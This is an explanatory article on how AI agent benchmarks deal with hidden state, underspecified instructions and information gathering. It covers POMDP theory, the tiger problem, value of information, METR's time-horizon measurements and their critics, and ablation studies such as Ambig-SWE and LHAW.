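# Hidden state, underspecified goals and information gathering in AI agent evaluations

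## What an agent is not told, and when it pays to find out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools (a file browser, an email client, a command line) and reading what they return. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Most benchmarks give the agent a goal and what it needs to achieve it. People who hand over work in an office seldom explain the goal fully or provide everything needed, so an agent there has to find out part of the task before it can do it. Some evaluations test that ability directly by cutting details out of the instructions, hiding the state of the environment or withholding the goal. The theory behind these evaluations is older than language models and comes from decision analysis and research on planning under uncertainty.

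An agent with access to a company's shared drive and email might be told only to "send the sales report to the team". It does not know which file the user means, since the drive may hold a draft and a final version, or reports for two quarters. It also does not know whether "the team" is the six people in regional sales or the forty on the department's mailing list, or which folders it is allowed to open. One folder might contain salary data that the user never meant an assistant to read.

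One problem is *partial observability*, which means that the agent's observations do not reveal everything about the environment that matters to its choice. The agent cannot tell whether a final version exists until it lists the folder. The other problem is *underspecification*, which means that the instruction leaves out or blurs something the agent needs in order to do the task as its author intended. "The team" is an *ambiguity* because it has several reasonable readings. The limits on what the agent may open are *missing information* because the instruction does not mention them. These categories overlap in practice. If the folder holds a single sales report, then "the sales report" was ambiguous only until the agent looked.

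The agent can look, ask or guess. Looking, which researchers usually call exploration, means taking an action mainly for what it reveals, such as listing the folder or checking who received last month's report. Asking, or clarification, means putting a question to the user to get information or permission. Guessing means acting on the most plausible reading without checking it. Looking uses up steps, and the user may not have wanted the agent to look there. Asking takes the user's time, and the user may not be available to answer. Guessing takes no extra steps or user time up front, but if the agent sends unapproved figures to forty people, nobody can take them back. The best response depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do and how easily the agent could learn more, and there is a standard way to calculate it.

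### Acting without seeing the state

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has six parts. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) took it from operations research and explained it for AI readers.

| Part | Meaning | In the sales-report task |
|---|---|---|
| States, *S* | Every way the world could be | Which files exist, what they contain, who is on each mailing list |
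| Actions, *A* | What the agent can do | List a folder, open a file, write to the user, send |
| Transition function, *T(s, a, s′)* | The probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* | Sending changes forty inboxes; opening a file changes nothing |
| Reward, *R(s, a)* | The expected immediate payoff of action *a* in state *s* | A gain for the right file in the right hands, a loss for a leak, a small charge per step |
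| Observations, *Ω* | What the agent can perceive | Folder listings, file contents, replies |
| Observation function, *O(s′, a, o)* | The probability of perceiving *o* after action *a* has led to *s′* | "Final" in a file's name is some evidence that the file is final |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Without the last two rows, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always sees the state. In both models the agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers who study language-model agents have adopted the same definition. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments that developers use to train and test agents, defines an environment as a POMDP in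 which the agent bases each action on everything it has done and seen.

An agent that reacts only to its latest observation does badly in a POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, which would do the same thing in all corridors that look alike. The robot needs a memory, but it can be compact. A *belief state* lists the probability of each possible state, given everything the agent has seen. If the agent computes it correctly, no other information from its past would help it choose better. A single best guess about the state is not enough, because an agent that is lost should behave differently from one that is nearly sure, even if both would guess the same location.

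The update follows from Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Suppose the agent holds belief *b*, takes action *a* and perceives *o*. Its new probability for each state *s′* is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is a prediction of the state the world is probably in after the action. Multiplying by *O* corrects this prediction for what the agent then perceived, and the division rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

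A small example from the same paper shows both steps. A robot is somewhere in a row of four cells with a wall at each end. The third cell is the goal, and it is the only one that looks different. The robot knows it is not at the goal, so it gives each of the other three cells a probability of one third. It then tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. Prediction alone gives the four cells probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The robot does not see the goal, which rules out the third cell, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the last cell has a probability of 0.74, so the robot has learned a good deal about its position without ever seeing the goal.

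Language-model agents do not ordinarily keep a belief of this kind. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out that they accumulate text where the theory calls for probabilities. The model reads a growing log of actions and results, and has to work out afresh at each step what the log implies. Two logs that support exactly the same belief may differ in wording or order, and the model may act differently on them. Their remedy is a separate program that computes the belief and shows the model only that. It improved returns in their tests, but it needs the transition and observation probabilities as input, and nobody has those for a company's shared drive. (The prediction step is also easy to lose. An earlier version of their own algorithm left it out, which gives wrong beliefs whenever the state can change.)

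### The goal as one more hidden variable

A basic POMDP has a fixed reward function that the planner knows. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) points out that this model covers uncertainty about the world but not about the task. The agent with the sales report is uncertain about both the world and its task.

The usual fix is to treat the goal as hidden state, like the contents of a folder. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function with a parameter, θ, that represents what the human wants. Both players see the state of the world, but only the human sees θ. Because the robot receives the human's actual reward, it does better by learning θ, without needing curiosity or deference as a separate objective. Games of this type are now called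 assistance games. The paper proves that any such game reduces to a single-agent POMDP whose hidden states are pairs of a world state and a value of θ, so 50 possible world states and 4 possible goals give 200 hidden states. It also shows that the robot can play optimally using only the current world state and its belief about θ.

In their game the state of the world is fully visible. The same belief update also works when both the state and the reward function are uncertain, because the agent can hold probabilities over pairs of the two. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026), a paper on planning for language-model agents, describes such an agent as ordinarily unable to observe either the state or the reward function directly while it works.

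Looking something up and asking the user then both update the agent's probabilities in the same way. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to "the team" meaning regional sales and 0.4 to it meaning the whole department. It then finds in the user's sent mail that last month's report went to the department. If that finding is three times as probable when the user means the department, the weights become 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 3, and after rescaling the department has a probability of two thirds. A reply from the user is handled with the same formula, but its likelihoods favor one meaning much more strongly. Kaelbling and colleagues included this in their account from the start, since a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. For example, a robot uses up time when it stops to ask the way, and it can learn that a corridor is a dead end by driving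 into the wall.

People differ from folders in that what an answer reveals about θ depends on how the person tends to answer, and a person may choose words or actions in order to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with an earlier model, the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues, which treats the human as part of the environment and so cannot represent the incentive to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the dependence on the person's behavior explicit for a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. How far a single placement should shift the robot's belief depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted the other shape.

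A practical system has to assume some model of the user and accept its errors. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play the user. The assistant cannot list every possible intent, so in the paper's question-answering tests a language model writes five candidates and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores are rescaled to add up to 1 and serve as the assistant's belief about the user's intent. This is far from exact Bayesian updating, but it can be computed for a request in ordinary English.

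### The tiger problem

The tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use in their 1998 paper, is the standard illustration of how sure an agent should be before it acts. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It gains 10 points for opening the right door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time.

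At the start, each door is equally likely to hide the tiger, so opening one at random has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. If the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to 0.85. Although the agent is now fairly confident, opening the right-hand door is still a bad bet, with an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 before subtracting the penalty for listening.

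If a second listen agrees with the first, the belief becomes 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), which is about 0.97, and opening is worth about +6.7. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and the agent returns to even odds.

| Agreeing listens | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

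If *p* is the agent's confidence that its chosen door is safe, opening it has an expected value of 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 100. The agent breaks even at *p* = 100/110, about 0.91. In general, with a gain *G* for being right and a loss *L* for being wrong, the break-even confidence is *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If the penalty for the wrong door were 10 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.5 and the agent could simply pick either door. This is why an agent unsure what "the team" means might reasonably guess when saving a draft but ask before sending it.

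Kaelbling and colleagues give a threshold of 0.90 for an agent with one move left, slightly below 0.91, because their version has no option of walking away. As *Convex Is Back* (2025) also explains, the alternative to opening is listening, which has a reward of −1. The expected reward for opening, 110*p* − 100, equals −1 when *p* is exactly 0.90.

When the agent has many moves ahead and the tiger is placed at random again each time a door opens, their solution is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the hearing is right only 65% of the time, the margin has to be five. The best margin also depends on whether the game repeats, because in a repeating game every extra listen delays the next reward. An agent that faces the doors only once, with no discounting, does better by waiting for a margin of three, which yields about 5.2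 on average after subtracting the penalties for listening, against 4.0 for a margin of two.

### What a piece of information is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it acts. The idea goes back to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). To compute it, we find the value of the best action for each thing the agent might learn, average these values weighted by how likely the agent is to learn each thing, and subtract the value of the best action available now. Finding out is worthwhile if the result is greater than the value lost in doing so.

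If an agent has to open a door, listening once raises its expected result from −45 to −6.5. The information is worth 38.5, and listening carries a penalty of 1. If the agent can also leave, for a result of 0, then leaving is its best action both before listening and after one listen, when opening a door is still worth only −6.5. The listen moves the agent's belief from 0.50 to 0.85 but is worth nothing, because no answer would have changed what the agent does. It would still score highly on a measure such as expected information gain, which is based on how much a question reduces uncertainty.

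Listening twice, however, is worthwhile. The two listens agree with probability 0.745, in which case opening a door is worth 6.7, and otherwise the agent can leave. The pair is therworth about 5.0 before subtracting 2 for the listening. An agent that looks only one step ahead misses this gain, because the first observation is useful only in combination with the second. Much real investigation works the same way. Opening a folder, for example, achieves nothing until the agent also opens the file. An agent told where the tiger was would collect 10 instead of 0, so no amount of listening can be worth more than 10 to an agent that is free to leave.

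Apart from any penalty for gathering it, information cannot lower the expected result of an agent that uses it well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a short proof. The agent can still do whatever it would have done without the answer, and in some cases it will find something better. The argument holds only if asking leaves the available actions and their payoffs unchanged, the agent's expectations about the answers are right, and the agent responds to what it hears. For example, an agent that always opens the left-hand door gets −45 on average however long it listens.

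Their assistant applies the rule to conversation. It asks a question only if the expected value of acting after the answer exceeds the value of acting now by more than the burden on the user of reading and replying. If the user can easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, acting is also a way of finding out, so the assistant asks less. The assistant looks only one question ahead, a limitation its designers acknowledge, and an agent using such a rule on the tiger problem with free exit would never listen.

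Longer reasoning alone does not seem to produce this kind of calculation. In the same experiments, GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, asked very few questions about ambiguous queries when its reasoning effort was set above low. It apparently used the extra reasoning to write a better answer for whichever interpretation it had assumed. Other small models showed a similar trend, but this is only weak evidence about the strongest models.

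### Why hidden state makes planning hard

A plan for a world with hidden state has to specify what to do after every possible series of observations, so it branches with each observation. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two possible sounds, there are 3 plans of one step, 27 of two steps, 2,187 of three and more than 14 million of four. Most of them are useless (only 5 of the 27 two-step plans are best for at least one belief), but a planner has to find out which. If the agent could see the tiger, the planner could work backwards from the last step, comparing three actions in each of two states at every step, and the work would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

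Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this gap is general. When the agent sees the full state, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. When the agent sees only part of the state, finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Nearly all complexity theorists expect that no polynomial-time method exists for these problems. Planning for an agent that observes nothing is easier but still hard (NP-complete), because the plan is a single sequence of actions with no branches. They also found that, even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent with modest time and memory while acting most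 likely could not act optimally.

*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers plans that can be written down compactly. Finding the best of these falls into a lower complexity class, but one that theorists still believe to be intractable. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that if the number of steps has no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

These worst-case results show that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. Two tasks can have the same number of states, actions and steps, yet one can be much harder because it hides its state. A time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, does not capture that difference. The results do not show that any particular office task is hard. The solution to the tiger problem, which also hides its state, fits in one sentence.

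Practical planners therefore approximate. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced a popular approximation called QMDP. It calculates how good each action would be in each state if the agent could see everything from the next step onwards, then averages those values, weighted by the agent's current belief about the state. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe QMDP as a fast heuristic. But it assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one step whatever the agent does, so it assigns no value to observations.

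How much that matters depends on the problem. In the original tiger problem, QMDP does listen, because listening, with a reward of −1, loses the least while the tiger's location is uncertain. It also opens a door at the same point as the optimal plan. But if the agent can also stand still for a reward of 0, QMDP values standing still exactly 1 higher than listening, because it assumes the tiger's location will be known on the next step either way. Standing still reveals nothing, so the agent makes the same choice on every step and never opens a door.

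## How time-horizon benchmarks specify their tasks

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates of the length of tasks that AI agents can finish. The tasks contain a fair amount of hidden state, since an agent may have to find a bug or work out a file format. But METR states the goal clearly, and for its original suite it checked that a person could succeed using the instructions provided. An agent can therefore score well even if it has little skill at working out what someone wants.

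### From tasks to a time horizon

A time horizon is measured in human working time, not in how long the agent runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single decisions that take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. The remaining seven, from the RE-Bench benchmark, are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours.

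To measure how long HCAST tasks take people, METR had contractors with relevant professional experience (about five years on average) work in the same environment as the agents, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The calculation excludes failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks itself.

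The agents attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR set a threshold that represents human performance, and anything below it counts as a failure. For each model it then fitted a logistic curve:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* sets how quickly the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer.

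Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a *β* of about 1 (with natural logarithms), which simplifies the formula to *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*). The curve then predicts a success rate of about 80% on a 15-minute task, 20% on a four-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task.

The smooth curve hides a lot of variation between tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so its success evidently depends a good deal on something other than length.

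The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 212 days, about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. They care more about this growth rate than about any one model's horizon, because forecasts are much more sensitive to it. In their example, starting from a model like OpenAI's o1, it would take about 4.8 years to reach tasks that take a person a month. If every horizon were half as long, reaching them would take 0.6 years longer, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer.

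### What the agent is given

An HCAST task starts with written instructions, usually ranging from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. The agent also gets the same tools that the human contractors had, and starter materials such as code, data and documentation. A program in the task environment computes the final score. There is no user to question, no colleague and no competing agent, and the environment typically changes only when the agent changes it.

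In POMDP terms, the agent knows roughly what the reward function is but has to discover the state. In one 56-minute task, the agent has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. In a nine-minute task, it has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Exploration matters in both tasks. The agent has nobody to ask, but whatever it needs is in the environment, on the internet or in its own knowledge.

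Agents have sometimes failed these tasks because they did not gather enough information. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by o1, a 2024 model, and found that it had abandoned the task early in 16 of them, often by submitting an answer before it had looked at all the relevant code or information. The older GPT-4 abandoned the task early in only 8 of 31 failed runs, but o1's failures came on harder tasks, so the comparison does not show that o1 was more careless. In other transcripts, they found that agents had improved greatly at recovering from mistakes but still struggled when they had to seek out information or had no clear feedback. These models are now old, so the counts are poor evidence about current ones.

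### The latest estimates

METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 and kept the method. In the announcement, METR (2026) noted that the new suite already had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advised against taking the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

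On November 20, 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with evidence on the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as far longer than the old ones and in some cases more open-ended. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figure of a week is rough because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

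The update also moves away from automatic scoring in a few tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to ordinary work, but a low grade is harder to interpret, because the model might have poor ideas or might have good ideas and misjudge what METR's staff would find useful.

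### The messiness analysis

Kwa and colleagues knew that their tasks were tidier than most jobs and tried to measure how much this mattered. They scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task by counting how many of 16 properties, which they called "messiness" factors, it had.

Several of the factors concern things the agent does not know or cannot see: whether it has to seek out information, whether the environment changes by itself, whether the instructions leave the scoring unexplained, and whether the agent lacks a ready-made way to check its work. Other factors have little to do with information, such as whether a resource is limited, whether the task came from real life, and whether it requires real-time coordination.

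The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. For comparison, the paper puts "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

Messier tasks were harder than their length predicted. Each extra point on the messiness score was associated with a success rate about 8.1% lower, relative to the rate predicted from length alone. If that predicted rate is 50%, one more point corresponds to a success rate of about 46%, and five more points to about 30%. Messiness accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in success relative to the length-based prediction (R² = 0.251), which is substantial for such a crude score.

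Success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. The paper found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. If messiness lowers success rates but doesn't slow their improvement, agents will reach any given success rate somewhat later on messy tasks, and the delay will stay modest.

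That is good evidence against the simple sceptical view that agents were improving only on the cleanest problems. It does not support much more than that, because the "messier" group is messy only by the standards of this suite. No task is above 8, so extending the straight line to 9 or 15 would be guesswork.

The total score also doesn't show which factors are present. A task could score 5 because it is novel, comes from real life, uses a limited resource, punishes mistakes and requires coordination, yet its instructions could still include everything the agent needs to know. Two groups with different totals might therefore differ very little in missing information. One kind of missing information is almost absent by design, because people had completed every task with the instructions provided. A task that left out a detail only the user knows, like the meaning of "the team" in the sales-report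 example, would fail that check unless a person happened to guess right. The similar trends are thus compatible with fast, slow or no progress at noticing that such a detail is missing.

### How the baseliner's knowledge changes the length of a task

Baseliners are people who are timed as they attempt the tasks, and what they already know affects the result. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees have but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. A package's maintainer, for example, remembers past bugs, knows where things are in the code and can tell whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix.

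METR measured the effect on five real issues from one of its own code repositories. Contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the maintainers did. METR also ran GPT-4o, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues. The models did worse than their time horizons predicted when task length was based on the maintainers' times, but their results were consistent with the predictions based on the contractors' times. That consistency is weak evidence with only five issues, but the gap between contractors and maintainers is large enough to take seriously.

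Suppose a maintainer needs 20 minutes for a fix, and an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours. With the simplified formula from above, the prediction depends heavily on who was holding the stopwatch:

| Person timed | Length of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | 20 minutes | 86% |
| Contractor, 5 times slower | 1 hour 40 minutes | 55% |
| Contractor, 18 times slower | 6 hours | 25% |

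The agent and the bug are the same in every row. If the ratios from those five issues held generally, a two-hour horizon in contractors' time would be between 7 and 24 minutes in maintainers' time. METR therefore recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

The contractor spends some of the extra hours reading code that the maintainer remembers, and the agent has to read it too. When METR uses contractors' times, the task length includes some of this exploration, so an agent that completes the task gets credit for the exploration as well as the fix. But reading the code doesn't reveal information that is missing from it, and the organisation's preference for a quick patch may not be written down anywhere.

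A different convention can even change the measured trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues whose time estimates are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same year. This is probably because the estimates were too low mainly for the easiest issues, which would make weaker models' horizons look too short and later progress look too fast.

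### Why designers remove ambiguity

SWE-bench Verified also shows how much work clear specification takes. The original SWE-bench took issues and fixes from public Python projects, gave the agent the issue text, and ran hidden tests on the agent's code. But people wrote those issues for colleagues who could ask questions, so many lack the information needed to identify the behavior that the tests check.

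For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 38% for underspecified problem statements and 61% for tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed every task with a serious problem of either kind or another major defect, about 68% of the sample, and published a set of 500. GPT-4o solved 33% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The filtering also removed faulty tests, so missing information explains only part of that difference.

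SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, aims at harder and longer changes. To deal with vague issues, human editors add a list of requirements to the original text and, where needed, the names and signatures of the functions that the tests will call. This keeps tasks that a filter might have removed, but it also supplies decisions that a developer on the project would otherwise have had to make or ask about.

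Specifying tasks clearly helps separate a lack of skill from failures caused by ambiguous instructions. Suppose an instruction has two equally reasonable readings, and the tests accept only one. An agent that programs perfectly but cannot tell which reading is intended will pass half the time, and its failures will look exactly like those of an agent that cannot program. METR gives fairness to both human baseliners and agents as its reason for using self-contained, well-specified tasks.

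Ambiguity would also distort the estimates of how long tasks take humans. Only successful attempts count toward the average, so a contractor who spent three hours building the wrong thing would be excluded, and the task's length would be based only on people who guessed correctly what was wanted. Ambiguity would also make runs less consistent if a person had to answer the agent's questions, since a person would not respond the same way every time, as a program checking a fixed answer does. Even a few broken tasks matter at high success rates, because if 2% of tasks are impossible, no agent can score above 98%.

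### What automatic scoring leaves out

A task can state clearly what a program should do and still leave out much of what its users expect. METR studied this in a small follow-up in August 2025, using 18 tasks from open-source repositories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced code that passed the maintainers' own tests about 38% of the time. People who reviewed the passing code as they would a colleague's contribution judged none of it ready to merge. The usual faults were missing tests for the new code, missing documentation, and poor formatting or code quality. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix the passing code.

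These percentages are rough because they come from 18 tasks and one model from early 2025, and current models may do much better. The repair time was about a third of what an experienced developer would have needed for the whole job, so the agent's work was still quite useful. METR now lists the result on its page of current measurements among the reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

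Some of the faults are ordinary poor workmanship. Others violate a standard that the maintainers left out of the issue because everyone who works on the project knows it. Automatic tests don't check for either kind of fault.

### METR's caveats and its critics

METR and its critics agree on more than the arguments about its chart suggest. Kwa and colleagues themselves list the main ways METR's tasks differ from real work: they are scored automatically, involve no other agents, set few limits on resources, allow few mistakes that cannot be undone and take place in environments that hardly change. Nine months later, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR that the suite also has no tasks with several rounds of interaction with a person. The author argued that there is therefore no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project alone or with a manager's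 feedback.

The same post raises a problem that better task-writing may not solve. Developers do a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Any task that a benchmark can grade automatically can also be used for this training, so such benchmarks will tend to overestimate performance on work that is harder to grade.

Statistical critics have mostly questioned the unit of measurement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both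 are tenfold increases.

The doubling time seems to be more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

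Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the broadest criticism. He argues that automatic scoring selects for clear-cut tasks, and he compares METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. He estimates that the real horizons at an 80% success rate are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI has also reported that its models do less well on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite, so there is little dispute that horizons are shorter on internal work.

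The size of the gap is much less certain. Naam derived the longer horizons in this comparison from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than from METR measurements. The two sides may also have measured task length differently. If the companies measured it by how long their own employees would take, the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers could explain a large part of the gap. That would leave a factor of roughly 2 to 8 to be explained by vaguer goals, stricter judging and errors in the extrapolation.

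## Removing information from a task and measuring the loss

Researchers can measure how much an agent relies on complete instructions by removing details from a task it already does well. They run the agent with the full instructions, then with a detail removed, and then with the detail still missing but with a way to ask for it. A simulated user, usually another language model, has the original instructions and answers the agent's questions.

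Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks with full instructions (the fully specified baseline), 50% with details removed, and 75% with details removed but questions allowed. Removing the details lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points, and asking questions recovered 25 of them. Without the run that allows questions, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent failed because the information was unavailable or because it never tried to get it.

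### Ambig-SWE: detecting, asking and using the answer

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary that kept the general problem and dropped the details needed to solve it. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the original issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files that needed changing. If a question went beyond these, it replied that it didn't have the information.

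The paper tests three skills separately. To test whether agents detect missing information, each agent received either the complete original issue or the summary and decided whether to ask questions. When the prompt mildly invited questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any for 44% of the summaries. When the prompt stressed that success depended on asking, that figure fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly for 3% of the complete issues. Most of the other models could barely tell summaries from complete issues, although the summaries were far vaguer. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, while Llama 3.1 70B, with the strongest encouragement, asked them for 94% of the summaries and 93% of the complete issues.

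Models also differed in how they asked questions. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, averaged six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four, but they obtained about the same amount of new information. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to read the code first and ask only about what it could not find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the user did not know.

To test whether agents use the answers they get, the researchers required them to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its score on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 reached 54% of its own. Asking raised success rates by up to 74% relative to runs with only the summaries. However, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes searched the code for the file to change even after the user had identified it.

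These models and the source benchmark are now old. *SLR-Eval* (2026) puts the best success rate on SWE-bench Verified at 97% by September 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. A model that has memorized an issue can fill in what the summary left out, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

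### How LHAW removes details

A summary drops many things at once, so it is hard to say which omission caused a failure. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a project at Scale AI, instead removes one or two identifiable details. It starts from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can choose and use tools from real software services, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro contains longer software changes.

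They kept only tasks that agents could already do reasonably well. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, each of three reference models had to succeed at least once in three attempts. TheAgentCompany was too hard for that rule, so they kept 13 tasks on which the models passed at least half of the checkpoints on average.

A language model then splits each instruction into segments, which are small pieces of information such as a file name or a threshold. It labels each segment as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or the context, and gives it two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Criticality* estimates how much damage a wrong value would do, and *guessability* estimates how easily the agent could recover the right one. Together they give a priority for removal:

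priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

If the grader looks for an output file with a specific name, the name scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent has no way to discover it. The name of an essential input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find the file by listing the folder.

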